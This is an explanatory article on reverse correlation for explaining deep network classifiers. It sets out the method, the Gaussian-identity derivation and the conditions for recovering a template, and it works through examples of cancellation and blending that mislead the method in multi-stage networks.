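# The limits of reverse correlation for explaining deep network classifiers

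## What is reverse correlation, and how is it applied to a trained classifier?

Reverse correlation is a method for finding out what a system responds to without looking inside it. An experimenter feeds the system random inputs, records each response, and relates the responses to the inputs, usually by averaging. Physiologists have used the method on nerve cells since the 1960s, and psychologists have used it on people. More recently, researchers have applied it to trained classifiers, which are programs that assign an input, such as a photograph or a voice recording, to one of several categories using numerical weights tuned on examples. The result is a picture the size of the input. Each point in it shows how strongly a higher input value at that point, such as extra brightness or loudness, was associated with one decision rather than another.

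### The experiment

Suppose the classifier sorts faces into female and male. The experimenter adds a random noise pattern to a starting image, gives the result to the classifier and records the decision. After repeating this a few thousand times with a new pattern each time, the experimenter averages the patterns that led to "female" decisions, does the same for "male" decisions, and subtracts one average from the other to get the classification image. Noise that doesn't affect the decision appears about equally in both groups and cancels out, so the image shows the noise that pushed the classifier toward one answer or the other.

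*Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* describes this experiment on VGG-Face, a face-recognition network that the researchers had retrained to classify gender. To get a starting image close to the border between the two classes, they morphed an average female face into an average male face in 500 steps, ran all 500 images through the network, and kept the 250th, which it classified as female with a probability of 54%. On every trial they overlaid this face with a new pattern of wave-like patches at five scales, from 2 to 32 cycles across the image.

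The starting image should be near the border because weak noise can change the classifier's decision there. If the image were an unmistakable face, the classifier would give the same answer every time, and one of the piles would stay empty. Experiments with people have the same problem. In *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*, Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues (2013) asked listeners to tell "aba" from "ada" in noise, and kept adjusting the level of the speech so that about 75% of the answers were right. At that level, the noise caused enough errors to be informative without reducing the listeners to guessing.

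The experimenter can also leave out the starting image and present noise alone. Noise-only experiments with human participants typically took thousands of trials per person, according to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, and putting a blurred face underneath the noise cut the number to several hundred.

A probe is one random input given to the classifier, either noise alone or noise combined with a starting image. The experimenter draws probes from a probe distribution, which has a centre, a spread and a shape. The pixels need not be drawn separately. In *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis*, the researchers drew random values in a compressed description of their recordings because this made the search more efficient. They gave each classifier between 9,800 and 20,000 probes, then subtracted the average of the probes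 it labelled "before deprivation" from the average of those it labelled "after deprivation".

### Four pixels and six trials

Reverse correlation can be done by hand on an image of four pixels, with noise that sets each pixel to +1 or −1. In this example, the classifier returns A when pixel 1 plus pixel 2 minus pixel 4 is greater than zero, and B otherwise. Pixel 3 has no effect. The experimenter doesn't know this rule and sees only the following record.

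| Trial | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | A |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | A |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | A |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | B |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | B |
| 6 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | B |
| Average of A trials | +1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | −1 | |
| Average of B trials | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | +1 | |
| A minus B | +2/3 | +2/3 | +2/3 | −2 | |

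The bottom row is the classification image. It has the right signs for pixels 1, 2 and 4, but it makes pixel 4 look three times as important as pixel 1 and gives the irrelevant pixel 3 as much weight as pixels 1 and 2. Six trials are too few. When the two decisions are about equally common, the chance error in each pixel is roughly 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and N is the number of trials. This is about 0.8 here and would be 0.02 after 10,000 trials. Four two-valued pixels allow only 16 patterns, and an experimenter who ran each pattern once would get exactly the classifier's weights, +1, +1, 0 and −1.

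### Two formulas

The calculation in the table is the two-class form. If $\bar n_A$ is the average noise on trials with decision A, and $\bar n_B$ the average on trials with decision B, the classification image is

$$c = \bar n_A - \bar n_B$$

Many experiments present two different signals, say an image of the digit 1 on some trials and of the digit 7 on others, with noise added to both. The trials then fall into four classes, one for each pairing of signal and decision. Writing the signal first and the decision second, the formula becomes

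$$c = (\bar n_{AA} + \bar n_{BA}) - (\bar n_{AB} + \bar n_{BB})$$

Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014), in *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, treat the two-class form as a special case of this one, in which the experimenter never presents a real A. They used it on people by asking online workers whether they saw a car, or some other object, in pictures generated from pure noise.

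The averages can be taken over the whole noisy images or over the noise alone, and the two can give different results. In the four-class formula, each signal is added once and subtracted once, so if the experimenter always presents the same A and the same B, the signals cancel even when whole images are averaged. The signals generally do not cancel in the two-class formula, because a classifier that usually labels digits correctly puts mostly 1s in one group and mostly 7s in the other. The difference between the group averages then resembles a 1 minus a 7, whatever the classifier relies on. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) ran this experiment on a network that separates 1s from 7s, and they accordingly use "classification image" only for the average over the noise patterns.

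The four-class formula also gives each class equal weight, however few trials it holds, so a rare error counts more than a common correct response. In *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, Ahumada (2001) recalls choosing the formula because the average noise from error trials looked clearer than the rest in his first visual experiments, though he knew the choice was arbitrary. His later analysis supported it, at least for an observer who weighs the input linearly. The noise has to overcome the signal to produce an error, so when errors are the rarer outcome, their average noise is stronger. Equal weights are close to optimal if the two signals are equally frequent and equally error-prone. Otherwise, a signal should get more weight the more frequent and error-prone it is.

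### Masks instead of added noise

So far, the probe has been the starting image plus a random pattern (additive noise). In a variant called "bubbles", the experimenter instead multiplies the image by a random mask that is mostly opaque, with a few soft-edged holes at random places. The experimenter then averages the masks for each decision to find which holes led to it.

Additive noise and masks measure different things. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products. Additive noise tests the weights directly. A mask value $m_i$ multiplies the image pixel $s_i$, so the sum consists of terms $w_i s_i m_i$. The average mask therefore reflects $w_i s_i$, blurred by the width of the holes, and a heavily weighted pixel that is zero in that image does not show up in it. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, showed mathematically that for noisy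 linear observers, masks recover much less information about how the observer processes an image than additive noise does. Masks remain reasonable for the narrower purpose of finding which visible parts of a given image a decision depended on.

### Templates and cascades

The weights in the four-pixel example form a template: a fixed set of weights, one per input element, by which a linear classifier sums its input. The sum is the decision variable, the number that the classifier computes before turning it into a decision. For an input $x$, a template $w$ and a constant $b$,

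$$d = w \cdot x + b, \qquad \text{decision A if } d > 0, \text{ otherwise B.}$$

Models of human observers, such as the one Varnet and colleagues use, add a random term to $d$ because a person who hears the same sound twice may give different answers. A trained network in ordinary use doesn't need this term.

A one-stage classifier like this applies a single template followed by a single nonlinearity. Here the nonlinearity is the threshold at zero, but it could also be a smooth curve that turns $d$ into a probability. Neuroscientists call this kind of classifier a linear-nonlinear (LN) model.

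A cascade has several linear stages with a nonlinearity after each, and a deep network is a cascade. Its first stage applies many templates to the input at once, stacked as the rows of a matrix $W_1$, and passes every result through a nonlinear function $f$. A common choice of $f$ leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The second stage does the same to the output of the first, and so on up to a last stage $L$:

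$$h_1 = f(W_1 x + b_1), \quad h_2 = f(W_2 h_1 + b_2), \quad \dots, \quad d = w \cdot h_L + b$$

The final number $d$ is again a decision variable. A network with many categories computes one such number, usually called a logit, for each category and chooses the category with the largest. Without the function $f$, the matrices would multiply out into a single matrix, and the whole network would reduce to one template. Because $f$ may cut values off at zero before a later stage uses them, in general no single set of pixel weights reproduces the result.

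For example, Borji and Lin trained a small network on handwritten digits. Its two convolutional layers apply the same small templates at every position in the image, its two pooling layers summarise neighbouring values, and its final layer combines everything into ten scores.

### Where the method came from

In *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli*, Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues (2004) trace the mathematics of reverse correlation to Norbert Wiener's 1958 work, which built on results Vito Volterra published in 1913. Wiener wrote the response of an unknown system as a series with a linear term, a term in products of two input values, a term in products of three, and so on. Researchers can estimate these terms by feeding the system white noise, whose values are uncorrelated from one moment or pixel to the next.

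De Boer and Kuyper brought the linear part of this into neuroscience in 1968, in research on hearing. A nerve cell responds with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and the experimenter averages the stretches of stimulus that came just before each one to get the spike-triggered average. Ringach and Shapley (2004), in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*, explain that the method is called "reverse" because the calculation works back in time from the response to the stimulus. Correlating forwards would give the same result, but spikes are rare, and working backwards skips the moments without one. Erich Sutter did the averaging without a computer in 1975, in a study of the visual cortex of cats. He used the recorded spikes to trigger a camera, which superimposed the stimuli preceding them on one piece of film.

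Ahumada came to the idea separately as a graduate student in 1965. His advisers suggested that he record the noise in which listeners tried to detect a tone and look for features of the noise that correlated with their answers. By 1971, he and Lovell were generating the sounds by computer and regressing listeners' ratings on the energy at each frequency. In 1996, he applied the method to vision, serving as the observer for 1,600 trials in which he judged whether two short lines were level with each other.

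In the hearing experiments, listeners weighted the frequencies differently when the tone was present than when it was absent, which a single linear filter cannot do. Ahumada's interpretation was that the listener combines several linear channels nonlinearly. So some of the earliest classification images came from a system that was not a one-stage classifier.

### Cheap trials, and a linear answer

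Reverse correlation needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works even when the classifier's weights and design are secret, or when it is not a neural network. Testing a trained network also takes very little time per trial. Each listener in the "aba" and "ada" experiment needed about three hours, spread over up to a week, to complete 10,000 trials. Borji and Lin ran a million noise images of 32 by 32 pixels through ResNet152, a large image classifier, in two and a quarter minutes on a single graphics processor, which is more than 7,000 trials a second. This speed makes it much easier to reduce the sampling error that spoiled the six-trial example.

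A classification image holds one number per pixel, so even with more trials it cannot show that one pixel matters only when another is bright. Borji and Lin call the method a first-order approximation. In Wiener's terms, it estimates only the linear part of the series, which, as Simoncelli and colleagues point out, describes a system completely only if the system is linear. Under suitable noise, the method still recovers the template of a one-stage classifier despite the nonlinearity, but this is not guaranteed for a cascade of stages.

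Even with a four-pixel image, reverse correlation can miss the pixels that matter. Suppose the classifier instead returns A when pixels 1 and 2 have the same sign and B when they differ. Half of the A trials have both pixels at +1 and half have both at −1, so each pixel averages zero. Each pixel is also +1 in half of the B trials, so its average there is zero too. The classification image is therefore blank over all 16 patterns, and blank apart from chance over a million random ones, although these two pixels determine every decision.

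## When does the averaged noise recover what the classifier uses?

Reverse correlation recovers the template of a one-stage classifier if the noise distribution has the right shape, the classifier's response isn't symmetric about the centre of the noise, and there are enough trials. The argument starts from an identity about Gaussian noise, in which each pixel value is drawn from a bell curve.

### The average gradient

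Let $x$ be a probe whose pixels are independent Gaussian values with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's response, which may be a logit, a probability, or a decision coded as 1 for A and 0 for B. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists one slope per pixel, the rate at which the response rises as that pixel gets brighter. With $E$ standing for the average over all probes,

$$E[x\,f(x)] = \sigma^2\,E[\nabla f(x)]$$

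An experimenter can measure the left side by multiplying each noise pattern by the response to it and averaging the products. The right side is the average gradient, so this measurement gives the classifier's average slopes without access to its weights. Statisticians call the identity Stein's lemma, physicists call it Novikov's theorem, and engineers use a version that Julian Bussgang published in 1952.

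The proof is short. For a single pixel, the Gaussian density $p(x)$ is proportional to $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$, so its slope is $p'(x) = -x\,p(x)/\sigma^2$. Substituting $-\sigma^2 p'(x)$ for $x\,p(x)$ gives

$$\int x f(x)\,p(x)\,dx = -\sigma^2\int f(x)\,p'(x)\,dx = \sigma^2\int f'(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

The last step is integration by parts, and its boundary term vanishes because the density falls to zero much faster than any ordinary response grows. With many pixels, the same steps apply to each pixel while the others stay fixed. If the experimenter adds noise $n$ to a starting image $s$, the left side becomes $E[n\,f(s+n)]$ and the slopes on the right are those around $s$.

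A hard decision seems to break the proof, since its slope is zero everywhere except at the border between A and B, where it is infinite. A post on a neuroscience blog, xcorr's *Reverse correlation*, gives a form that avoids the problem by taking the slope of the average response instead of averaging the slopes:

$$E[n\,f(s+n)] = \sigma^2\,\nabla_s\,E[f(s+n)]$$

If the starting image shifted slightly, the share of A decisions would change smoothly, even when each single decision jumps from 0 to 1, because the noise blurs the border between the classes.

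The classification image from the previous section is a rescaled version of the same average. If a fraction $p_A$ of the probes lead to decision A, then the average noise is $E[n f]/p_A$ on A trials and $-E[n f]/(1-p_A)$ on B trials. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$c = \frac{E[n\,f]}{p_A(1-p_A)}$$

The denominator is the same for every pixel, so it affects only the picture's contrast. When the two decisions are equally common, $c$ is four times $E[n f]$. Dividing $E[n f]$ by σ² instead gives the first-order kernel, the weights of the linear function that best fits the response under that noise. xcorr obtains this kernel by ordinary least-squares regression.

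The identity holds for any classifier, including a deep network, whose gradient generally differs from one probe to the next. It also explains the blank image at the end of the previous section. If a classifier returns A when pixels 1 and 2 have the same sign, brightening pixel 1 favours A when pixel 2 is positive and B when it is negative. The two effects are equally common, so they average to zero.

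### One template and one nonlinearity

A one-stage classifier has the response $f(x) = g(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is the template and $g$ the nonlinearity, with any constant $b$ absorbed into $g$. By the chain rule, its gradient is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$. The gradient points along $w$ at every input, and only its size and sign vary. Averaging therefore gives

$$E[x\,f(x)] = \sigma^2\,E[g'(w \cdot x)]\;w$$

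The result is proportional to $w$ for any $g$, unless $E[g']$ is zero. No experiment of this kind could determine the length of $w$, because doubling every weight and stretching $g$ horizontally by the same factor leaves all the responses the same.

Take two pixels with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, noise with σ = 1, and a classifier that returns A when $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ is above zero. Because $w$ has length 1, the weighted sum is itself a Gaussian value with standard deviation 1. The average of the positive half of that bell curve is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80. The average noise on A trials is therefore $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,w$, or about (0.48, 0.64), and on B trials it is the negative of this. Their difference, the classification image, is

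$$c = 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;w \approx (0.96,\ 1.28)$$

The two numbers are in the ratio 3 to 4, as the weights are.

The exception is when $g$ rises as much as it falls over the range of the noise. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, give squaring and full-wave rectification (taking the absolute value) as examples. A classifier that returns A when $w \cdot x$ is either above 1 or below −1 gives every probe and its negative the same label, so the probes in each class average to zero. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck, in *Features and dimensions*, found the same problem in H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly that responds the same way when light and dark stripes trade places. The average stimulus before a spike showed nothing statistically significant, although the cell was clearly responding to the stripes.

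Once the template is known, the experimenter can also recover $g$. Simoncelli and colleagues did this by computing the template's weighted sum for every input, sorting the inputs into bins by that sum, and finding the share in each bin that produced a response. They recovered both the template and $g$ for a simulated neuron that fired 950 spikes over 20,000 random inputs. Without assuming a single template, the experimenter would have to bin the inputs by all their pixel values at once, and the number of bins would grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

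### Why a round cloud of noise is enough

A geometric argument gives the same result without calculus. Any probe is the sum of a part along $w$ and a part at right angles to it. Reversing the second part gives a mirror-image probe with the same weighted sum, so a one-stage classifier responds to both in the same way. If the noise is spherically symmetric, meaning that its density depends only on distance from the centre, the two probes are equally likely. The parts at right angles to $w$ therefore cancel when each pile is averaged, and whatever remains lies along $w$.

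This argument doesn't require a smooth $g$ or Gaussian noise. Probes spread evenly over the surface of a sphere would also work. The classifier doesn't have to be deterministic either, as long as the probability of each decision depends only on $w \cdot x$.

Physiologists often cite *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) for this use of averaging. *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques* (Paninski, 2003) turned it into a theorem with a converse. Given enough data, the average converges on the right template if the noise is spherically symmetric and the average of $w \cdot x$ over the inputs that triggered a response is not zero. If the noise lacks that symmetry, there is some nonlinearity for which the average converges on the wrong template.

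### Correlated noise

Experimenters often use noise in which nearby pixels vary together. The wave-like patches in the VGG-Face experiment are an example. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix $C$, whose entries record how strongly each pair of pixels varies together, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck, who also apply the identity twice to treat pairs of inputs, give the general form

$$E[x\,f(x)] = C\,E[\nabla f(x)]$$

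For a one-stage classifier, the average noise is then proportional to $C w$, the template smeared by the noise correlations. Suppose two pixels have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and the classifier uses only pixel 1, so that $w = (1, 0)$. The average is proportional to (1, 0.5). Pixel 2 gets half the weight of pixel 1 because it tends to be bright when pixel 1 is.

Multiplying the average by the inverse matrix $C^{-1}$ undoes the smearing and gives (1, 0). The experimenter usually knows $C$ because they designed the noise. Simoncelli and colleagues describe the same correction as changing coordinates to make an elliptical cloud of probes spherical, averaging, and then changing back.

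The correction magnifies chance error in any pixel pattern that the noise contains little of. A pattern with a hundredth of another's variance has ten times its error. If the noise never contains a pattern, $C$ has no inverse, and no calculation can recover that part of the template. For example, patches with frequencies only up to 32 cycles across the image give almost no information about sensitivity to much finer detail.

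### Noise of the wrong shape

With non-Gaussian noise, the average can be wrong even with independent pixels and unlimited trials. For the two-pixel classifier with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and a threshold at zero, the average is different for each of four common kinds of noise.

| Noise | Classification image | Pixel 1 divided by pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | (0.96, 1.28) | 0.75, the true ratio |
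| Uniform between −1 and +1 | (0.50, 0.81) | 0.62 |
| Binary, each pixel −1 or +1 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Sparse, one pixel −1 or +1 and the other 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |

With binary noise, pixel 2 always outweighs pixel 1, so pixel 1 never affects a decision and does not show up in the averaged noise. With sparse noise, each pixel acts alone, and all positive weights have the same effect. The four-pixel example in the previous section also used binary noise, but it gave the right template because its three active weights were equal in size.

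The direction of the error depends on the nonlinearity. If decision A required a weighted sum above 1.3, only uniform probes in one corner of the square would qualify, and their average would give the two pixels nearly equal weight. Simoncelli and colleagues found a bias towards the corner when they simulated uniform noise and an S-shaped nonlinearity. In a second simulation, with sparse noise over ten inputs, the average was heavily biased towards a single input.

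Physiologists still commonly use binary and uniform noise because they are easy to generate and have high contrast, which makes neurons fire more. Simoncelli and colleagues trace the usual defence of this non-Gaussian noise to work such as Chichilnisky's. The argument is that the template varies smoothly compared with the size of a pixel, so no single pixel dominates the weighted sum of pixels, and a sum of many small independent terms is close to Gaussian. This defence doesn't extend to sparse noise, where only one pixel at a time is nonzero.

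For some response functions, the average recovers the weights $w$, up to scale, under a much wider range of noise. If the response is linear, so that $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the average is $\sigma^2 w$ for any noise whose pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, gives half of that if each probe is also as likely as its negative and the cutoff is at $w \cdot x = 0$. An experimenter testing a linear classifier can therefore avoid the problem by recording the logit instead of the decision.

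Images also have a limited brightness range, and clipping values outside it makes Gaussian noise slightly non-Gaussian. In the fly experiment, clipping affected only about 1% of the values. Real photographs are a more serious problem because their pixel values are far from spherically symmetric. For such inputs, Paninski proposed searching for the template whose weighted sum best separates inputs that triggered a response from those that did not, as judged by a general measure of the difference between two distributions. The search finds the right template under very general conditions but takes much more computation than averaging.

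### How many trials are enough

The previous section gave the chance error per pixel as $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, which can be derived from the variance of an average. If each pile holds $N/2$ trials, a pixel's average in one pile has a variance of about $2\sigma^2/N$. The two piles' averages are independent, so the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, $4\sigma^2/N$, and the chance error is its square root. This formula slightly overstates the error because the values within a pile vary a little less than the noise as a whole, but the excess is negligible when the template is spread over many pixels.

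The signal in each pixel shrinks as the template spreads out. A template of length 1 spread evenly over $d$ pixels has weights of size $1/\sqrt{d}$, so with a threshold at zero the classification image has values of size $2\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing by the chance error gives

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt{N/d} \approx 0.8\sqrt{N/d}$$

For a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit, $d$ is 784, and 10,000 trials would give a ratio of about 2.9 and a correlation of about 0.94 between the estimated template and the true one. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so reaching the same ratio would take about 1.9 million trials. Stronger noise doesn't help in this case, since σ cancels. If the template is confined to ten pixels, the ratio for those pixels is about 25 after 10,000 trials, however large the rest of the image is.

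An uneven split between the decisions makes the estimate worse. If the two-pixel classifier returned A only when the weighted sum exceeded 2, it would return A for about 2.3% of probes. The classification image would grow to about (1.46, 1.94), still in the ratio 3 to 4. But the chance error after 10,000 trials would grow proportionally more, from 0.02 to about 0.07, so the signal-to-noise ratio would fall by more than half. This is another reason to choose a starting image near the border.

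xcorr recommends pairing every probe with its negative, which makes the noise average exactly zero over the experiment and can reduce the error in some circumstances. Pairing removes the error that comes from any part of the response that stays the same when the noise changes sign. It is wasteful for a classifier with a threshold at exactly zero. The negative probe then always gets the opposite decision and adds nothing that the first probe hadn't already supplied, so half the trials are redundant.

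### More than two classes

Borji and Lin average the white noise that a classifier assigns to each class and treat the result as an estimate of the template used for that class. Suppose a linear classifier with many classes computes a logit $w_k \cdot x + b_k$ for each class $k$ and chooses the largest. The average for class $k$ is then not the template $w_k$.

It is easiest to see why by starting with the probabilities that a network usually computes from its logits, $p_k = e^{d_k}/\sum_j e^{d_j}$, where $d_k$ is the logit for class $k$. Differentiating $p_k$ and applying the Gaussian identity gives

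$$E[x\,p_k] = \sigma^2 \sum_{j \neq k} a_{kj}\,(w_k - w_j), \qquad a_{kj} = E[p_k\,p_j]$$

The result is a weighted sum of template differences. The weight $a_{kj}$ is large if class $j$ is often nearly tied with $k$, and close to zero if it never is. Hard decisions give a sum of the same form, but the weights depend only on probes at the border between $k$ and $j$, where those two classes lead all the others.

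If two classes have the templates (3, 1) and (3, −1) and equal constants, pixel 1 has the largest weight in both, but it never affects the choice because it changes both logits equally. The classification image is proportional to (0, 2), the difference between the templates. More generally, adding the same pattern to every template leaves every decision unchanged, so no amount of decision data can reveal it. In the symmetric case where every pair of classes competes equally often, the average for class $k$ is proportional to $w_k$ minus the mean of all the templates.

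The average for class $k$ can also change when the experimenter adds or removes a different class, even though $w_k$ stays the same. This fits a general result from Schwartz and colleagues that the average for a neuron with several filters is a combination of those filters and need not match any of them. In a linear classifier, recording the logit for class $k$ avoids this mixing, because $w_k$ is the only weight vector that affects that logit.

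### The conditions together

A classification image converges on a classifier's template, up to its length, when all of these hold:

1. The noise is spherically symmetric about its centre, or it is correlated Gaussian noise and the experimenter multiplies the average by the inverse covariance.
2. The noise varies in every pattern of pixels that the template might contain.
3. The nonlinearity shifts the average of $w \cdot x$ on trials with a given decision away from its average over all trials.
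4. The number of trials is several times the number of pixels, or of the pixels that matter if they are few.
5. The choice is between two classes, and it depends on the input only through one weighted sum. A deep network generally fails this condition however many trials the experimenter runs.

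## What goes wrong when nonlinear stages are stacked?

Averaging recovers a one-stage classifier's template because the gradient at every input lies along that template. In a cascade of nonlinear stages, the gradient's direction changes from input to input, so the average mixes different directions and may not match the gradient at any input the network receives.

### How the gradient changes with the input

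A ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input. When it is on, it passes its weighted sum to the next stage. When it is off, it outputs zero, and small changes to its inputs have no effect. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to one template plus a constant. In the notation of the first section, with a matrix $D_\ell$ for each stage that has a 1 on its diagonal for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off, that template is

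$$\nabla d = W_1^T D_1\, W_2^T D_2 \cdots W_L^T D_L\, w$$

When the input changes enough, some units switch and the template changes with them. The network therefore divides the input space into regions, each with its own template. The first-order kernel is the average of these templates, weighted by the share of probes that fall in each region.

For a network with a single stage of ReLU units and no constants, the average is easy to work out. Suppose unit $j$ has the template $w_j$ and the next stage multiplies its output by $v_j$. With noise centred on zero, each unit is on for half of the probes, so

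$$E[\nabla f] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j v_j\, w_j$$

Removing the ReLUs would leave a linear network with the template $\sum_j v_j w_j$. The first-order kernel is exactly half of that template, so it depends on the weights but contains no information about what the ReLUs do with them.

Even the gradient at a single input can be a poor guide to a network's response, because it gives only a linear approximation around that input, as Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021) point out in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps*. They gave a photograph of two dogs to Xception, an image classifier, which assigned 99.98% to English springer and 0.01% to Border collie. A plain gradient map marked both dogs for both breeds. When the researchers recomputed the gradient step by step while blurring the pixels that mattered least, the map linked the front dog to the springer label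 and the back dog to the collie label. They show only a handful of photographs and have no independent evidence of which dog the network used for which label, but the two maps clearly differ. Reverse correlation averages over many such gradients, which adds a second approximation.

The examples below use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, so $E[x f]$, the average gradient, and the first-order kernel are all equal.

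### Cancellation

Consider a network with two input pixels and the decision variable

$$f = |x_1 + x_2| - |x_1 - x_2|$$

Four ReLU units are enough to build this function, since $|z| = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. The output has the sign of $x_1 x_2$, and its magnitude is twice the smaller of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$. The network therefore classifies the input as A when the pixels have the same sign and B when they differ, which is the rule that produced a blank image at the end of the first section. Its gradient takes four values.

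| Probe | Share of probes | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 positive and larger in size than pixel 2 | 25% | $2x_2$ | (0, 2) |
| Pixel 1 negative and larger in size than pixel 2 | 25% | $-2x_2$ | (0, −2) |
| Pixel 2 positive and larger in size than pixel 1 | 25% | $2x_1$ | (2, 0) |
| Pixel 2 negative and larger in size than pixel 1 | 25% | $-2x_1$ | (−2, 0) |

The gradient has length 2 at every probe, but the four gradients average to (0, 0). The formula for a single ReLU stage also gives (0, 0). The units' templates are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The next stage adds the outputs of the first two units and subtracts those of the last two, so the weighted templates sum to zero.

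Testing each pixel separately with a more general statistic doesn't help much. Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, object that correlation registers only linear relationships, so they test for any kind of statistical dependence instead. But this network's decision is statistically independent of pixel 1. Whatever value pixel 1 takes, pixel 2 is equally likely to match its sign or not, so A and B stay equally likely. A dependence test could detect that the logit depends on pixel 1, because the logit's magnitude is never more than twice that of pixel 1. It would also detect dependence in the decision if the experimenter thought of testing the product $x_1 x_2$ as a feature, which Reimers and colleagues' method allows.

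Cancellation also occurs when a unit responds to a feature in either polarity. An edge detector that responds to both light beside dark and dark beside light can compute $|x_1 - x_2|$ with two ReLU units. Its gradients are (1, −1) on half of the probes and (−1, 1) on the other half, so they average to zero. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a standard model of a complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex. The model squares the outputs of two oriented filters and adds them. It fired 4,298 spikes over 50,000 random stimuli, and the average stimulus before a spike had no visible structure, although the filters did appear in the variance of those stimuli.

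In the network above, the two blank pixels determine every decision, so a blank area does not show that those pixels have no influence. Borji and Lin write that correlations close to zero occur at locations with no influence on the responses. This is right for a one-stage classifier whose nonlinearity is not symmetric, but not for this network. Collecting more trials makes the misreading more convincing, because the chance error shrinks while the area stays blank.

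Training need not balance a network's weights exactly, so partial cancellation is probably more common than a perfectly blank image. Suppose the edge detector weights one polarity slightly less and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. The first-order kernel is (0.1, −0.1), which is only the difference between two large effects. An experimenter would see a faint preference for light on the left, although the network responds to the opposite edge 80% as strongly.

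### Blending

A network can also respond to any one of several patterns. Suppose it detects a bright spot in any of four places by outputting the largest pixel value, $f = \max(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$. ReLU units can compute this because $\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. On each probe, the gradient is 1 for the brightest pixel and 0 for the other three. Each pixel is the brightest on a quarter of the probes, so the first-order kernel is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

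A network that takes the mean of the four pixels has the same kernel but responds differently to a single bright spot. If one pixel has the value 4 and the others are 0, the maximum is 4 and the mean is 1.

The same calculation works for any $K$ templates of length 1 at right angles to each other. By symmetry, each gives the largest match on $1/K$ of the probes, and the average gradient is

$$E[\nabla f] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k$$

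The classification image is the average of all the templates, each weighted by $1/K$. An input of length 1 in the shape of this average gives a response of only $1/\sqrt{K}$, while any single template of the same length gives 1. With 100 templates, the average pattern is a tenth as effective as any one template. Someone who sees only the classification image may wrongly conclude that the network has one large template and responds best to the whole of it.

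The image also takes more trials to emerge. Chance error falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of trials, so a weight that is $K$ times smaller needs about $K^2$ times as many trials to stand out. If the experimenter records only decisions, and A and B are equally common, the weights shrink a little more slowly than $1/K$. The number of trials needed is then about 8 times that for a single template when $K$ is 4, 33 times when it is 10, and 1,700 times when it is 100. Schwartz and colleagues measure error differently, as the angle between the estimate and the true direction. This angle grows with the number of pixels and shrinks as the average vector gets longer. By that measure, the number of trials needed grows as $K$ times the number of pixels. Since $K$ templates at right angles need at least $K$ pixels, the number of trials is again at least of order $K^2$.

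#### Pooling over position

Convolutional networks contain this kind of maximum by design. After a convolutional layer applies its template at every position, a max-pooling layer keeps the largest result from each group of positions. Reimers and colleagues trained an extreme case, with one template of 3 by 2 pixels followed by a maximum over the whole image, to tell a box from a cross. When the input to a network like this is noise alone, its first-order kernel is the average of copies of the template placed at every position.

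Overlapping copies of a template can cancel in the image that reverse correlation produces. For example, the template (−1, 2, −1) detects a bright line. If a network applies it at every position around a ring of pixels, each pixel lies at the centre of one copy and on the flank of two others, so its total weight is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The resulting image is blank, even though the network responds more strongly to bright lines than to dark ones. In an ordinary image, which has borders, the copies overlap unevenly at the edges and some weight remains there. An experimenter might then conclude that the network relies on the edges of the picture.

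A form of blending may explain one of Borji and Lin's results. Many of their classification images for handwritten digits resembled the digits, but those for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, didn't resemble the objects. They suggest this is because the photographs are less well aligned. A network that must recognise a frog in many positions would have many frog templates, and the classification image would average them, although their experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

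Averaging blends filters with different orientations in the same way. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron with four filters at different orientations. The neuron squared each positive filter output, discarded the negative ones and added the results. The average stimulus before a spike had a round centre with a surround of the opposite sign, and no orientation. Someone who saw only this average would describe the neuron as a spot detector. Schwartz and colleagues therefore warn against treating recovered filters as physical mechanisms in the cell.

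#### Uncertainty in human vision

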